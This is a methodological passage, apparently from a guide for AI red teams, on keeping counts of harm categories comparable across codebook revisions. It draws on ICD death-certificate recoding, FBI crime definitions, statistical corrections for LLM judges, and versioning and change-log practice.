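The recoded 80% was not a random sample, because software did most of the recoding and rejected more than 450,000 certificates, including many that mentioned rare causes or complications of surgery. Staff had recoded only 13,703 of these by hand when the report came out. The team still treated the sample as random, arguing that a death from heart disease, for example, should be about as likely to stay under heart disease whether or not the software could process its certificate. They left out results for causes that the sample clearly represented badly. A red team that bridged only its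 easiest transcripts would have less reason to treat them as a random sample, because the difficult ones are often the borderline cases whose codes change under a new definition.

The *comparability ratio* is a category's count under the new version divided by its count under the old one, on the same cases. Anderson and colleagues calculated it for each cause on a list of 113 causes of death. They had to sort the deaths under both revisions into this list because the older list combined accidents with the adverse effects of medical treatment. If they had divided a count from one list by a count from the other, the ratio would have reflected changes in the headings as well as changes in the rules.

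| Cause of death | Ninth revision | Tenth revision | Comparability ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.195 | 1.187 to 1.203 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.554 | 1.540 to 1.568 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.000 | 0.996 to 1.004 |
| Syphilis | 33 | 21 | 0.636 | 0.404 to 0.869 |

The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.698, because the tenth revision treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions. If a certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, for example, the stroke now counts as the underlying cause. Published deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, so deaths fell only 0.7% when both years are counted under the new rules.

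The kidney cancer totals are identical, but Anderson and colleagues give a standard error of 0.0022 for the ratio, which implies that about 220 deaths left the category and about 220 others joined it. The standard error would be zero if every death had kept its category. A *correspondence table* shows such exchanges by listing how many cases moved from each old code to each new one.

Mistakes in applying the new version also affect a ratio. Part of the apparent fall in deaths from viral hepatitis came from an error in the software's decision tables. For motor vehicle accidents, the first ratio was 0.853, because the tenth revision required certificates to specify a "motor" vehicle. US officials then decided that an accident on a road or highway was enough, and the ratio rose to 0.975. When a red team first applies a new definition to old attempts, it may likewise find that the definition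 needs another edit. It should make that edit before coding the bridge sample, or code the affected attempts again.

### Why a ratio may not carry over to another round

In the 400-attempt example, the comparability ratio for hate is 140/120, or 1.17, and the ratio for self-harm is 30/40, or 0.75. "Emotional dependence" has no ratio because version 1 had no code for it, so the denominator would be zero.

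Suppose the team has bridged only round 1 and wants to express round 2's 130 hate attempts in version 1 terms. Dividing 130 by the ratio gives about 111. Round 1 had 120 under version 1, so the number of hate attempts seems to have fallen by about 9.

This calculation assumes that the attempts version 2 added to the category make up the same share of hate in both rounds. In round 1 they were 20 of 140, or one in seven. Round 2 may have been different:

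| Round 2 hate attempts that count only under version 2 | Round 2 count under version 1 | Change from round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | +10 |
| 15 | 115 | −5 |
| About 19, as the ratio assumes | About 111 | About −9 |
| 30 | 100 | −20 |

If round 2 contained none of the newly included kind, the correct figure is 130, and hate rose under version 1 although the ratio indicates a fall. The ratio therefore depends on the attempts as well as the two codebooks. To tell which row is right, the team has to code some of round 2 under both versions too.

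The same problem affected Alzheimer's disease. Nearly all the deaths that the tenth revision added to this category had previously been coded as presenile dementia. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths under the old Alzheimer's code rose by 6%, while those under presenile dementia rose by 32%. Anderson and colleagues therefore put the ratio at 1.69 or more for 1998, compared with 1.55 for 1996, although both ratios compare the same two revisions. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 deaths gives about 3,100 fewer deaths than adding the two old categories together. Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9.

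Ratios can also differ between groups within a single year. The CDC warns that its ratios may not be accurate for deaths in a particular age, race or sex group, because the mix of causes of death differs between groups. A red team should be similarly careful about applying a ratio from crowdworkers' attempts to domain experts' attempts, or a ratio from text conversations to conversations with images.

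### Choosing the attempts for a bridge sample

A bridge sample that seems large overall can be far too small for the rarer codes. Suppose round 1 had ten times as many attempts in the same proportions, for a total of 4,000, and 400 of them carried the self-harm code under version 1. The team draws 100 at random and codes them under both versions. The sample contains 10 self-harm attempts, and 3 of them move to another code. The best estimate is that 30% of self-harm attempts move, but the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%, or from 43 to 241 of the 400.

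The syphilis ratio was also imprecise, because only 33 of the study's 1.85 million deaths were classified as syphilis under the ninth revision.

The team can improve the estimate without coding more attempts if it samples more heavily from codes that are small or likely to change. It might draw 40 attempts from "self-harm", 40 from "other" and only 20 from the codes it expects to be stable. If 12 of the 40 self-harm attempts moved, the estimate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to 18–45%.

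The sample no longer has the same mix as the round, so the team has to weight the results. Each sampled attempt stands for the number of attempts under its old code divided by the number sampled from that code:

| Old code | Attempts in the round | Sampled | Moved to "emotional dependence" | Each stands for | Estimated number moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 400 | 40 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
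| Other | 1,000 | 40 | 12 | 25 | 300 |
| Hate, violence and fraud | 2,600 | 20 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| **All** | **4,000** | **100** | **24** | | **420** |

Without weights, the team would see that 24% of its sample had moved to "emotional dependence" and might estimate 960 such attempts instead of 420.

Sampling lightly from the supposedly stable codes makes the estimate less reliable, because a single unexpected case among those 20 attempts would add 130 to it. Finding no such cases does not prove that none exist, since a sample of 20 could easily miss a change that affected 10% of the attempts. The team should check a code more thoroughly if any edit could plausibly have affected it, even indirectly.

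The team also has to choose attempts at random within each code. If coders pick the ones they remember as difficult, the team will overestimate how many attempts change codes. Hand-picked attempts are useful for testing whether the new definitions are clear, but the team should keep them out of the estimate.

### Two definitions of rape in US crime statistics

The FBI compiles crime reports from police forces in the United States. For more than 80 years, the only rapes it counted were forcible rapes of women by men. From 2013 it also counted rapes of male victims, other forms of penetration, and offences without physical force. The FBI's *Rape addendum* cautions against treating the resulting increase as evidence of more sexual violence.

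Many police agencies could not change their record systems in time and kept reporting under the old definition. But 6,328 of the 18,415 agencies in the programme already filed details of each incident, including the victim's sex and the type of offence, so the FBI could apply both definitions to the same records without anyone rereading the case files. It counted 26,994 rapes under the old definition and 38,250 under the new one, a comparability ratio of 1.417.

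A red team can prepare for revisions in the same way by recording specific facts about each attempt as well as its harm category. If coders have noted whether each self-harm attempt concerned food, the team can later move starvation diets into or out of the category without rereading any transcripts. This works only for distinctions the team thought to record.

National estimates for 2013 were 82,109 rapes under the old definition and 113,695 under the new one. The 2012 estimate, under the old definition, was 85,141. The 2013 estimate under the new definition is 34% higher than that, but under the old definition the number fell by about 4%.

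Neither of the two national figures is a complete count. According to the method note in GSA's *Sustainable Development Goals*, a US government statistics site, each police force reported under only one definition. Statisticians estimated each force's figure under the other definition from the proportions in the detailed incident records, using separate proportions for populations of different sizes. The national figures therefore have the same weakness as any bridge that covers only part of the data. If the newly included offences were more common in places that did not file detailed records, the estimates would be wrong. The FBI acknowledged that nobody had shown the detailed records to be representative of the whole country, and it expected the increase to vary from state to state.

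### Recoding with a language model

An LLM judge can recode thousands of attempts at little cost, but it may not follow the revised definitions. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested this with codebooks that political scientists use to classify protests, political violence and party manifestos. They point out that a model can recognise a protest in the ordinary sense and still apply a codebook wrongly. For example, one project counts rallies in support of a person or policy as protests, while another excludes them.

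They found that the models relied partly on the names of the codes. Accuracy fell when they replaced the names with uninformative ones or swapped them between definitions. One model labeled a passage about education spending "welfare", although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category.

These were small open models from 2023 and 2024, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to surpass the results soon. The tests are still useful to a red team choosing a judge. In one, the researchers added a rule that a category does not apply to any text that mentions an elephant, and added a mention of elephants to the text. A model passes only if it rejects the category when both changes are present and keeps it otherwise. A red team could run the same test with its own codes before relying on a judge to apply a new exclusion.

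Training on about 21,000 human-coded examples raised one model's F1 score on the political violence codebook from 0.53 to 0.82. A red team that has just revised a definition will rarely have that many examples coded under the new version, but the researchers noted that most of the improvement came from about the first tenth of the training data.

#### Correcting the judge with human labels

A team can also leave the judge as it is and measure its error. The judge recodes everything, people recode a random sample, and the team uses the difference between them to correct the total. In its simplest form, this is *prediction-powered inference*:

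corrected share = judge's share of all attempts + (human share − judge's share in the sample)

Suppose the judge applies version 2 to the 4,000 attempts and labels 1,260 of them as hate, or 31.5%. The correct number is 1,400, but the judge has largely kept to the old definition. People then code a random 400 of the attempts:

| | Judge: hate | Judge: not hate |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: hate** | 121 | 19 |
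| **Human: not hate** | 4 | 256 |

In this sample, people labelled 140 attempts as hate (35%) and the judge labelled 125 (31.25%). Adding this 3.75-point gap to 31.5% gives a corrected share of 35.25%, or 1,410 attempts, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give a similar estimate, 35%, but with a margin of 4.7 points.

The correction helps because the judge's labels match the coders' on most attempts, so the difference between them varies less than the labels do. For a rare code, even a fairly accurate judge can make the estimate less precise. If only 1% of attempts belong under a code and the judge's labels differ from the human ones on 2% of all attempts, the simple correction gives a margin about 40% wider than the human labels alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that later versions of the method use the judge's labels more efficiently,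 and that estimates can also depend on whether researchers keep the judge's probabilities or only its top choice. A 55% probability of "hate" gives less information than a 95% probability, but both produce the same label.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that replacing the judge's labels with human ones wherever they exist, and keeping the judge's labels for the rest, can leave bias from the judge's errors in the final estimate. In the example, this would add only 15 attempts to the judge's 1,260, leaving the total about 125 too low.

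#### When some attempts are likelier to reach a human

The simple formula needs an ordinary random sample. *Design-based supervised learning* also works when people code more of some categories than others, as in the bridge sample described above. It gives each attempt a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (r / π)(y − g)

Here g is the human label predicted from the judge's label and other facts about the attempt. The actual human label, y, is 1 if the attempt belongs under the code and 0 if not. The indicator r is 1 if a person coded the attempt and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that a person would code it. The team adds up the corrected values to estimate the count.

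Suppose g is 0.2 for an attempt that belongs under "emotional dependence", and people code 10% of such attempts. The attempt's value stays at 0.2 if nobody codes it and becomes 0.2 + 0.8/0.1, or 8.2, if someone does. Neither value makes sense as a label, but the average over many random draws is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2, which is 1, the correct value. The calculation uses separate portions of the human-coded data to make the predictions and to correct them, so that the model can't look accurate just because it has learned the answers.

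The method works even if the judge is badly biased, but the team must know each attempt's chance of being coded by a person, and that chance must be above zero. Sending people only the attempts the judge was unsure about would break this rule, because they would never see the judge's confident mistakes. The team can still concentrate on uncertain attempts if it also gives the rest a small, known chance of selection.

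In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared both corrections, using four models to label four collections of text. They repeated each test 250 times. On average, both methods came closer than the expert labels alone to the results of having experts label every text. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference but was less consistent. On a collection of misinformation, it did worse than prediction-powered inference and worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

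Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues estimated how features of a text, such as its length, related to its label. A red team would usually estimate a simple share, which is easier, so it might need fewer than 200 labels for a common code but could need many more for a rare one.

Both corrections assume the human labels are right. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address the more realistic case where two coders label a random sample and an expert settles some of the labels. Their method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations and tests based on Wikipedia comments, this produced 10–17% less error than using the expert's decisions alone, provided the coders' labels were informative.

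Two coders may make the same mistake, so Chew and Williams require that cases on which the coders agreed also have a known chance of being reviewed by the expert. They define the correct label as the one the expert would assign under the team's rules, so the method will not correct errors caused by poor rules.

These corrections apply only to totals. In the hate example, the team would have a good estimate of the total, 1,410, but could not say which attempts the judge had missed, apart from those in the human-coded sample. The team also needs human labels from every round it wants to compare, because a correction from one round can be wrong for the next. For example, a judge that misses coded insults will miss more of them in a round where attackers used them more often.

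### Adding new codes back up to their parent

If an old code has split cleanly, the team can follow the rule that Tempest-Walters proposes and add up the counts for the new codes that record the old one as their parent. This continues the old series without recoding anything.

Adding neighbouring codes together can also hide movement between them. Deaths coded as bronchitis fell by about 60% when Anderson and colleagues applied the tenth revision, mostly because many certificates that also mentioned obstructive lung disease moved to a different code. Both codes belong to the group of chronic lower respiratory diseases, whose total rose by less than 5%. Most of that increase came from deaths previously coded as pneumonia, which is outside the group.

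The rule fails when a new code draws on two parents. "Emotional dependence" took 10 round 1 attempts from "self-harm" and 30 from "other". Recording only one parent gives the wrong totals:

| | Self-harm | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Actual round 1 count under version 1 | 40 | 100 |
| All 40 dependence attempts added to self-harm | 70 | 50 |
| All 40 added to "other" | 30 | 90 |

Neither version restores the old "other" count, partly because 20 of its attempts also moved to the wider definition of hate.

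"Alcoholic liver failure", a new category in the tenth revision of the ICD, is a real code of this kind. It covers deaths from liver failure in which the certificate also mentions alcoholism or chronic hepatitis. The ninth revision put many of these deaths under alcohol dependence or unspecified chronic hepatitis, so neither old category could be the new code's only parent.

The team could record both parent codes and divide the new code's attempts between them in proportion. A quarter of the round 1 dependence attempts came from self-harm, so the team would return a quarter of round 2's 50, or 12.5, to that code. With the 30 already there, that makes about 43 self-harm attempts under version 1. But the proportion could have changed between rounds, just as the share of newly included hate attempts could, so the team can be certain only of the earlier range of 30 to 80.

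A safer approach is to combine all the codes that exchanged attempts. In round 1, hate, self-harm and "other" had 260 attempts under version 1. Those three codes plus emotional dependence also have 260 under version 2, because no attempts entered or left the group. The total for any such group is comparable across versions, but this one is nearly useless because it combines racist jokes, starvation diets and everything coded "other". Violence and fraud can still be compared individually.

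Before adding up the counts for the parts of a split code, the team can use a small bridge sample to check whether attempts moved into or out of the original category. For example, coders could apply both versions of the codebook to 50 attempts from "fraud" and 50 from neighbouring codes. If they find that attempts moved between "fraud" and its neighbours, the team should estimate how many moved instead of adding up the new codes.

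### Starting a new series

Sometimes the team has neither the old transcripts nor enough facts about each attempt to estimate how the new definition would change the old count. The new definition may also be so different that an adjusted old count would mean little. In either case, the team can publish the last count under the old version, start again under the new one, and leave a visible gap between them. Readers can then compare only rounds coded under the same version.

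If the team has the resources to code a few rounds under both versions, it can make the change less abrupt. In 2013, the FBI had only one year of data under its new definition of rape, so it kept using the old one in its trend tables. It later showed figures under only the old definition for years before 2013, under both for 2013 to 2017, and under only the new one after that.

Publishing two series creates a risk that someone will add them together. In 2024, the FBI discovered that this had happened on its public website. Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024) reproduces the FBI's notice. The website had shown 198,687 rapes for 2023 instead of 120,437, and 1,346,134 for 2017 to 2023 instead of 891,094, an overcount of 51%. A red team that stores two codes for each attempt could make the same mistake if its software counts labels rather than attempts, and a category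 whose definition hadn't changed would appear to have doubled.

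## Version numbers, change logs and published codebooks

Recoding, bridge samples and adding codes back to their parent all depend on written records. A team that has lost the wording of version 1 cannot apply it to new attempts. Readers also need to know which version produced a count to tell whether the count needs correcting.

### What a codebook entry should contain

Researchers at the CDC worked out a format for codebook entries in the 1990s. In *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis* (1998), MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues gave each code six parts. An invented entry for "self-harm" might look like this:

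| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Self-harm |
| Brief definition | Attempts to get help or encouragement for hurting oneself |
| Full definition | The red teamer tries to make the model encourage, explain or help to hide deliberate harm to the user's own body |
| When to use | Include starvation diets, even if the user calls them weight loss |
| When not to use | Exclude questions about recovery. Attempts to make the chatbot replace human company go under "emotional dependence" |
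| Example | A user asks the chatbot to praise a plan to stop eating |

The exclusions are especially useful after a revision, because they name the neighbouring codes to which attempts may have moved. But none of the six parts shows when a definition took effect or what it replaced. Someone reading this entry in 2028 could not tell whether the rule about starvation diets applied to attempts coded in 2026.

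Reyes, Bogumil and Welch (2024), in *The Living Codebook*, fill part of this gap. They argue that researchers should document how they created, refined and debated their codes, as well as how far coders agreed. Their *living codebook* has four parts:

- a database that tracks the initial codes, and a final one for completed codes
- a list of definitions and key terms, for conversations about the codes
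- memos
- a "difference list" that explains the reasoning where codes did not match

In a red team, the two databases would roughly correspond to the working codebook and the frozen copy. The difference list may help readers of the counts most, because it shows which category boundaries are uncertain. If two coders disagreed about crash diets and the lead coder decided to include them, a reader would know that the self-harm count depends on that decision, but not how many attempts it affected. Reyes and colleagues aim to make analysis transparent, not to keep counts comparable, so a red team needs some further records.

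### Permanent identifiers and version stamps

Each code needs an identifier that survives renaming. If "fraud" is C03, the team can rename it "financial deception" and its software can still match the old and new counts. The team should issue these identifiers from one shared file. ATLAS.ti, a program for coding texts and other material, gives every code a unique ID, and its *Merging Projects* warns that if users add the same codes separately to the desktop and web versions, the IDs will differ and combining the projects will duplicate every code.

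An entry can keep its identifier while its definition changes. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of cyberattack techniques, has an entry numbered T1070. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2022) records that MITRE renamed this entry from "Indicator Removal on Host" to "Indicator Removal" and changed its scope to account better for attacks on cloud systems. Counts of T1070 from before and after that change are therefore based on different definitions.

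MITRE also gives each entry its own version number, and a red team could do the same for its codes. After the revision in the 400-attempt example, "hate" would become C01 version 2, while "violence" would remain C02 version 1. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) separates *revoked* entries, which another entry has replaced, from *deprecated* ones, which have no replacement. A red team could label its retired codes the same way.

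The team also has to stamp each coded attempt with the codebook version, the date, and the coder or judge:

| Attempt | Code | Codebook version | Coder or judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0217 | C04 self-harm | 1 | Coder A | 12 March |
| 0217 | C08 emotional dependence | 2 | Coder B | 17 June |

Coder B added a row and left the first one unchanged. Regulators expect something similar in medical research. *Addressing researcher fraud* quotes US Food and Drug Administration guidance that an audit trail must capture every change, who made it, when and why, without obscuring the original information. If a red team saves both rows, it can build a correspondence table whenever it needs one. But if it doesn't select a single version before counting, it will count attempt 0217 twice.

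The easiest way to record an LLM judge is to give each combination of model release, prompt and settings a short name, such as "judge 4", and describe it once in the log.

### A number that shows what readers can compare

Programmers usually number software releases according to whether other people's programs will still work with them, so version numbers can mislead readers of test results. Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 AI tests from the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* counts a fix to a scorer as a "patch", the smallest kind of change, in the version number for the whole package. But a scorer fix can change a model's results.

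Each test in Inspect Evals has its own version, such as 3-A. *Task Versioning* tells maintainers to raise the number whenever a change, such as one to the prompts, data or scoring, could make the same model's results non-comparable. They change the letter when users have to run the test differently. The software records the version in the log of every run, so a reader can check whether two results are comparable without knowing their history.

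Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The change from version 3-A to 4-B raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. If GPT-4o ran on the older version and GPT-5 on the newer one, some or all of GPT-5's higher score might come from the extra time.

One comparability number would work for a red team, but three would tell readers more, because they can recover the old totals after some revisions:

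| Change | Example | New version | What readers can compare with version 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording fix | Correcting a typo in "fraud" | 1.0.1 | Every count |
| Code added within one existing code | Splitting "fraud" cleanly in two | 1.1.0 | Every count, after adding the two parts together |
| Changed boundary | Widening "hate" | 2.0.0 | Only the codes that the log lists as unaffected |

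Adding a code that takes attempts from several older codes, as "emotional dependence" does, changes the boundaries of those codes and so raises the first version number. Versions 1 and 2 in the 400-attempt example would be 1.0.0 and 2.0.0.

A team may call a change a wording fix when it moves a category's boundary. To check, coders can apply both wordings to borderline attempts. If none of 60 randomly chosen borderline attempts changes code, the true share of such attempts that would change is probably below 5%. If several do, the team should raise the first part of the version number, unless the changes came from inconsistent coding.

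### The log entry for version 2

The change log should have a dated entry for each version. For the 400-attempt example, it might look like this, with invented dates, memo numbers and coders:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 |
| Date and author | 2 June, lead coder |
| Changes | Split "fraud" (C03) into "impersonation" (C06) and "financial scams" (C07). Widened "hate" (C01) to include insults in code words. Added "emotional dependence" (C08) |
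| Reasons | Memo 14 (fraud), memo 17 (hate), memo 21 (emotional dependence) |
| Coding, added 25 June | Coders B and D applied version 2 to round 2 from 3 to 12 June, then to all 400 attempts from round 1 from 15 to 24 June |
| Comparable with version 1 | Violence. Fraud, if readers add C06 and C07 |
| Not comparable with version 1 | Hate, self-harm and "other". For round 1, use the version 2 counts of 140, 30 and 50 |
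| No version 1 count | Emotional dependence. Round 1 has 40 under version 2 |
| Known problem | The coders did not mix the two rounds, so drift during June could affect the comparison |

The log can cite the memos instead of repeating them. The last field is easy to leave out, but a reader who sees a difference of ten hate attempts between rounds will want that information.

The entry also needs a correspondence table. The rows below show where round 1 attempts were under version 1, and the columns show where they went:

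| Version 1 | Hate | Violence | Impersonation | Financial scams | Self-harm | Emotional dependence | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Violence | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Fraud | 0 | 0 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Other | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| **Version 2 total** | **140** | **80** | **25** | **35** | **30** | **40** | **50** | **400** |

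The zeros show that the fraud split was clean and that no attempt moved out of "hate", which a reader could not learn from the totals. If the team had coded only a bridge sample, it would publish the number of attempts sampled from each old code next to the estimates.

### AusClinBench's release table

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) is a good example of how to show readers which results they can compare. By October 2026, the benchmark had tested 28 AI models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which groups get a government-funded vaccine. It measures accuracy rather than harm, but its questions and scoring have changed much as a codebook does. The first two columns below condense Epstein's release table, and the third applies his rule that a score is comparable only with scores from the same version or from later versions that only added models.

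| Release (2026) | Change | Comparable with the previous release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, July | First run, with 10 models | First release |
| 1.1, September | 15 models added, two questions repaired and given fixed answer options | No |
| 1.2, September | Nine more questions given fixed answer options | No |
| 1.3, October | Two models added | Yes |
| 1.4, October | One model added | Yes |
| 1.4.1, October | One wrong answer key corrected | No |

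For release 1.2, Epstein replaced free-text answers because the scorer had been rejecting correct ones for how they were written, such as "2-6" with a longer dash. Every model's score rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. Someone comparing one model's score from 1.1 with another's from 1.2 could mistake the rise for better medical knowledge.

Release 1.4.1 was numbered as the smallest kind of change, but it affected more scores than 1.3 or 1.4. One answer key relied on a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had superseded. Correcting the key raised the scores of 18 models by about 0.7 points and lowered those of eight. Epstein could rescore the saved answers to the plain question, but not those to the version that supplied the relevant rule, because the models had read the outdated text.

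Adding models also sometimes changed the older models' scores. Epstein at first excluded questions that no model had answered correctly. When a new model answered one, the question was restored and counted against all the older models. Together with the two repaired questions, this moved the July scores by up to about 1.4 points. A red team would face a similar problem if it published only codes with at least ten attempts and grouped the rest under "other". A rare code that reached ten in the second round would move out of "other", even though nobody had edited the codebook.

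The release table should also be read with the notes around it, because the release number alone would not show differences in how the models were run. The three models added in October ran through a different service from the other 25, without the same settings, and Epstein advises readers to treat them as a separate group.

Dates show whether someone changed a rule after seeing the results. Epstein discloses that he raised the pass mark for the leading model from 90% to 95% after the results of release 1.2 were known. The model's result is inconclusive under either mark, but readers could not have checked this without the disclosure. A red team that narrows "self-harm" just after seeing a high count for its newest model should expect readers to ask whether the count prompted the change.

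### What software keeps after a merge

Programs for qualitative analysis make it easy to merge codes, but some keep little history. In Dedoose, the user chooses which of two codes to keep, and the program moves the other code's excerpts into it and deletes the other code, as Dedoose's *Merge Codes* explains. In NVivo, the user copies one code into another and then deletes the original, according to the University of Copenhagen's *5. Merging and editing codes-2*. NIPO's *Nfield Code Version 1.1* warns that users cannot undo a merge in Nfield Code, which sorts survey answers.

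When codes are merged, ATLAS.ti adds a comment to the surviving code that lists the merged codes and includes any comments they had, according to ATLAS.ti's *Merging Codes*. The comment doesn't record which passages carried each code. Suppose a red team merges "forged bank letter" and "forged medical note" into "forged document", then decides a year later to count financial forgeries. The comment would show that the two codes once existed, but coders would have to reread the attempts coded "forged document" to find the bank letters.

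Rock, an open-source package for the programming language R, has better options for merging codes. Its *Merge two or more codes* page explains how to record the decision and its justification, and how to write the relabelled texts to new files instead of replacing the old ones. These steps are optional, so a hurried user can skip the justification. Whatever program it uses, a team should export the codes for every attempt before merging any.

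Several software companies, including the makers of ATLAS.ti and NVivo, helped draft a common export format so that researchers could move projects between programs. The format, described in REFI-QDA's *Exchange of processed data between qualitative data analysis software packages* (2019), gives each code a permanent identifier and a name, and allows a colour and a description. It has no dedicated field for a code's version, the date the code took effect or the codes it replaced. A file of the whole project can link notes to codes and record who applied a code and when, but a file of the codebook alone can do neither. A team that shares only the codebook file therefore needs to send its change log and memos separately. It could also put the version number at the start of each description.

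### Cost and pressure to freeze too early

For a small team short on time, recoding takes far longer than keeping records. Inspect Evals notes a similar burden in testing models, where getting comparable scores means rerunning older models on the new version of a test or running new models on the old one, and both can be expensive. A version stamp takes one column in a spreadsheet, and a log entry may take an hour. A team without time for even that should at least save a dated copy of the codebook and the original labels, because it can't recreate labels once a program has overwritten them. It can reconstruct much of a log from these copies.

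A more serious objection is that version numbers discourage useful changes. If every new boundary breaks a series of counts, a team may keep a poor definition so that its counts stay comparable. One answer is to separate drafting the codebook from counting with it. *Directly Observing and Characterizing Adolescents' Self-Generated Social Media Posts* describes a team that began using a preliminary codebook in April 2023 and refined it until June 2024. They added a code only after more than one person had raised the theme more than once and the team had agreed. They kept a dated record of revisions and finalised the codebook when coders stopped finding new themes.

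A red team can rarely wait 14 months, and attackers will keep inventing things to try, so it makes more sense to freeze the codebook for one round at a time. During the round, coders can attach a short note, such as "possible emotional dependence", to attempts they put under "other". The count stays on one version, and the team can use the notes when it drafts the next. A team that finds a definite mistake during a round should still correct it, as Epstein did with the wrong answer key, and recode the affected attempts.

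### When a team cannot release its transcripts

A team may be unable to publish its transcripts because some contain dangerous instructions or personal details, and publishing others would let developers train on the tests. It can still release its codebook. Library Carpentry's *Saving and Sharing Qualitative Data* notes that sharing only a codebook lets others create a parallel set of codes without the risks of sharing raw data. According to the UK National Archives' PRONOM entry *Codebook Exchange Format*, a codebook file contains the names and descriptions of codes but not the coded material. The descriptions may still include examples that coders pasted from real transcripts, so the team should check for these and replace them with invented or paraphrased ones before release.

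Definitions alone do not let readers check a count. The team could also publish:

- the change log and correspondence tables
- the agreement between coders for each category
- a table with one row per attempt, giving its round, the model, its codes under each version and whether it succeeded, but not its text

Outsiders could use the last item to recalculate every count, share and success rate and to see how many attempts carry two codes, but they could not tell from it whether the codes were right. The team may have to remove red teamers' identities or combine rare categories, because a single row about an unusual attack could identify the person who made it.

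Redaction can affect the counts. If a team starts removing names before coding, coders may no longer recognise an attempt to harass a particular politician. *Transparent qualitative model-building in high-stakes digital governance* recommends logging changes to redaction rules along with changes to code definitions, which would let a reader spot such effects.

Epstein takes a similar approach with AusClinBench. He publishes the results, methods, change log and 30 of the 142 questions, but keeps the other questions and the models' raw answers private. He acknowledges that outsiders can use the public questions to check the method, but must rely on his code and report for the remaining figures. He also suggests publishing a *hash* of the private questions, a short string computed from a file, which changes if the file is altered. If a red team published a hash of its transcripts, an auditor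 who later got access could confirm that the files hadn't changed. The auditor could then code a random sample under both versions of the codebook and compare the results with the published correspondence table.

### A rule for readers with two counts

A reader comparing counts should first find out which codebook version produced each one. If the versions differ, the reader should check whether the boundary of the code being counted changed. The reader also needs to know whether the unit, the coders or judge, and the instructions to attackers stayed the same.

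It is reasonable to decline the comparison if:

- either count has no codebook version
- the boundary moved and nobody applied one version to attempts from both rounds or published a usable estimate
- the code is new and nobody looked for it in the older attempts
- the coders or judge changed and nobody checked them on the same attempts

In the 400-attempt example, a reader can compare the published violence counts directly, but has to take the round 1 self-harm figure from the change log.
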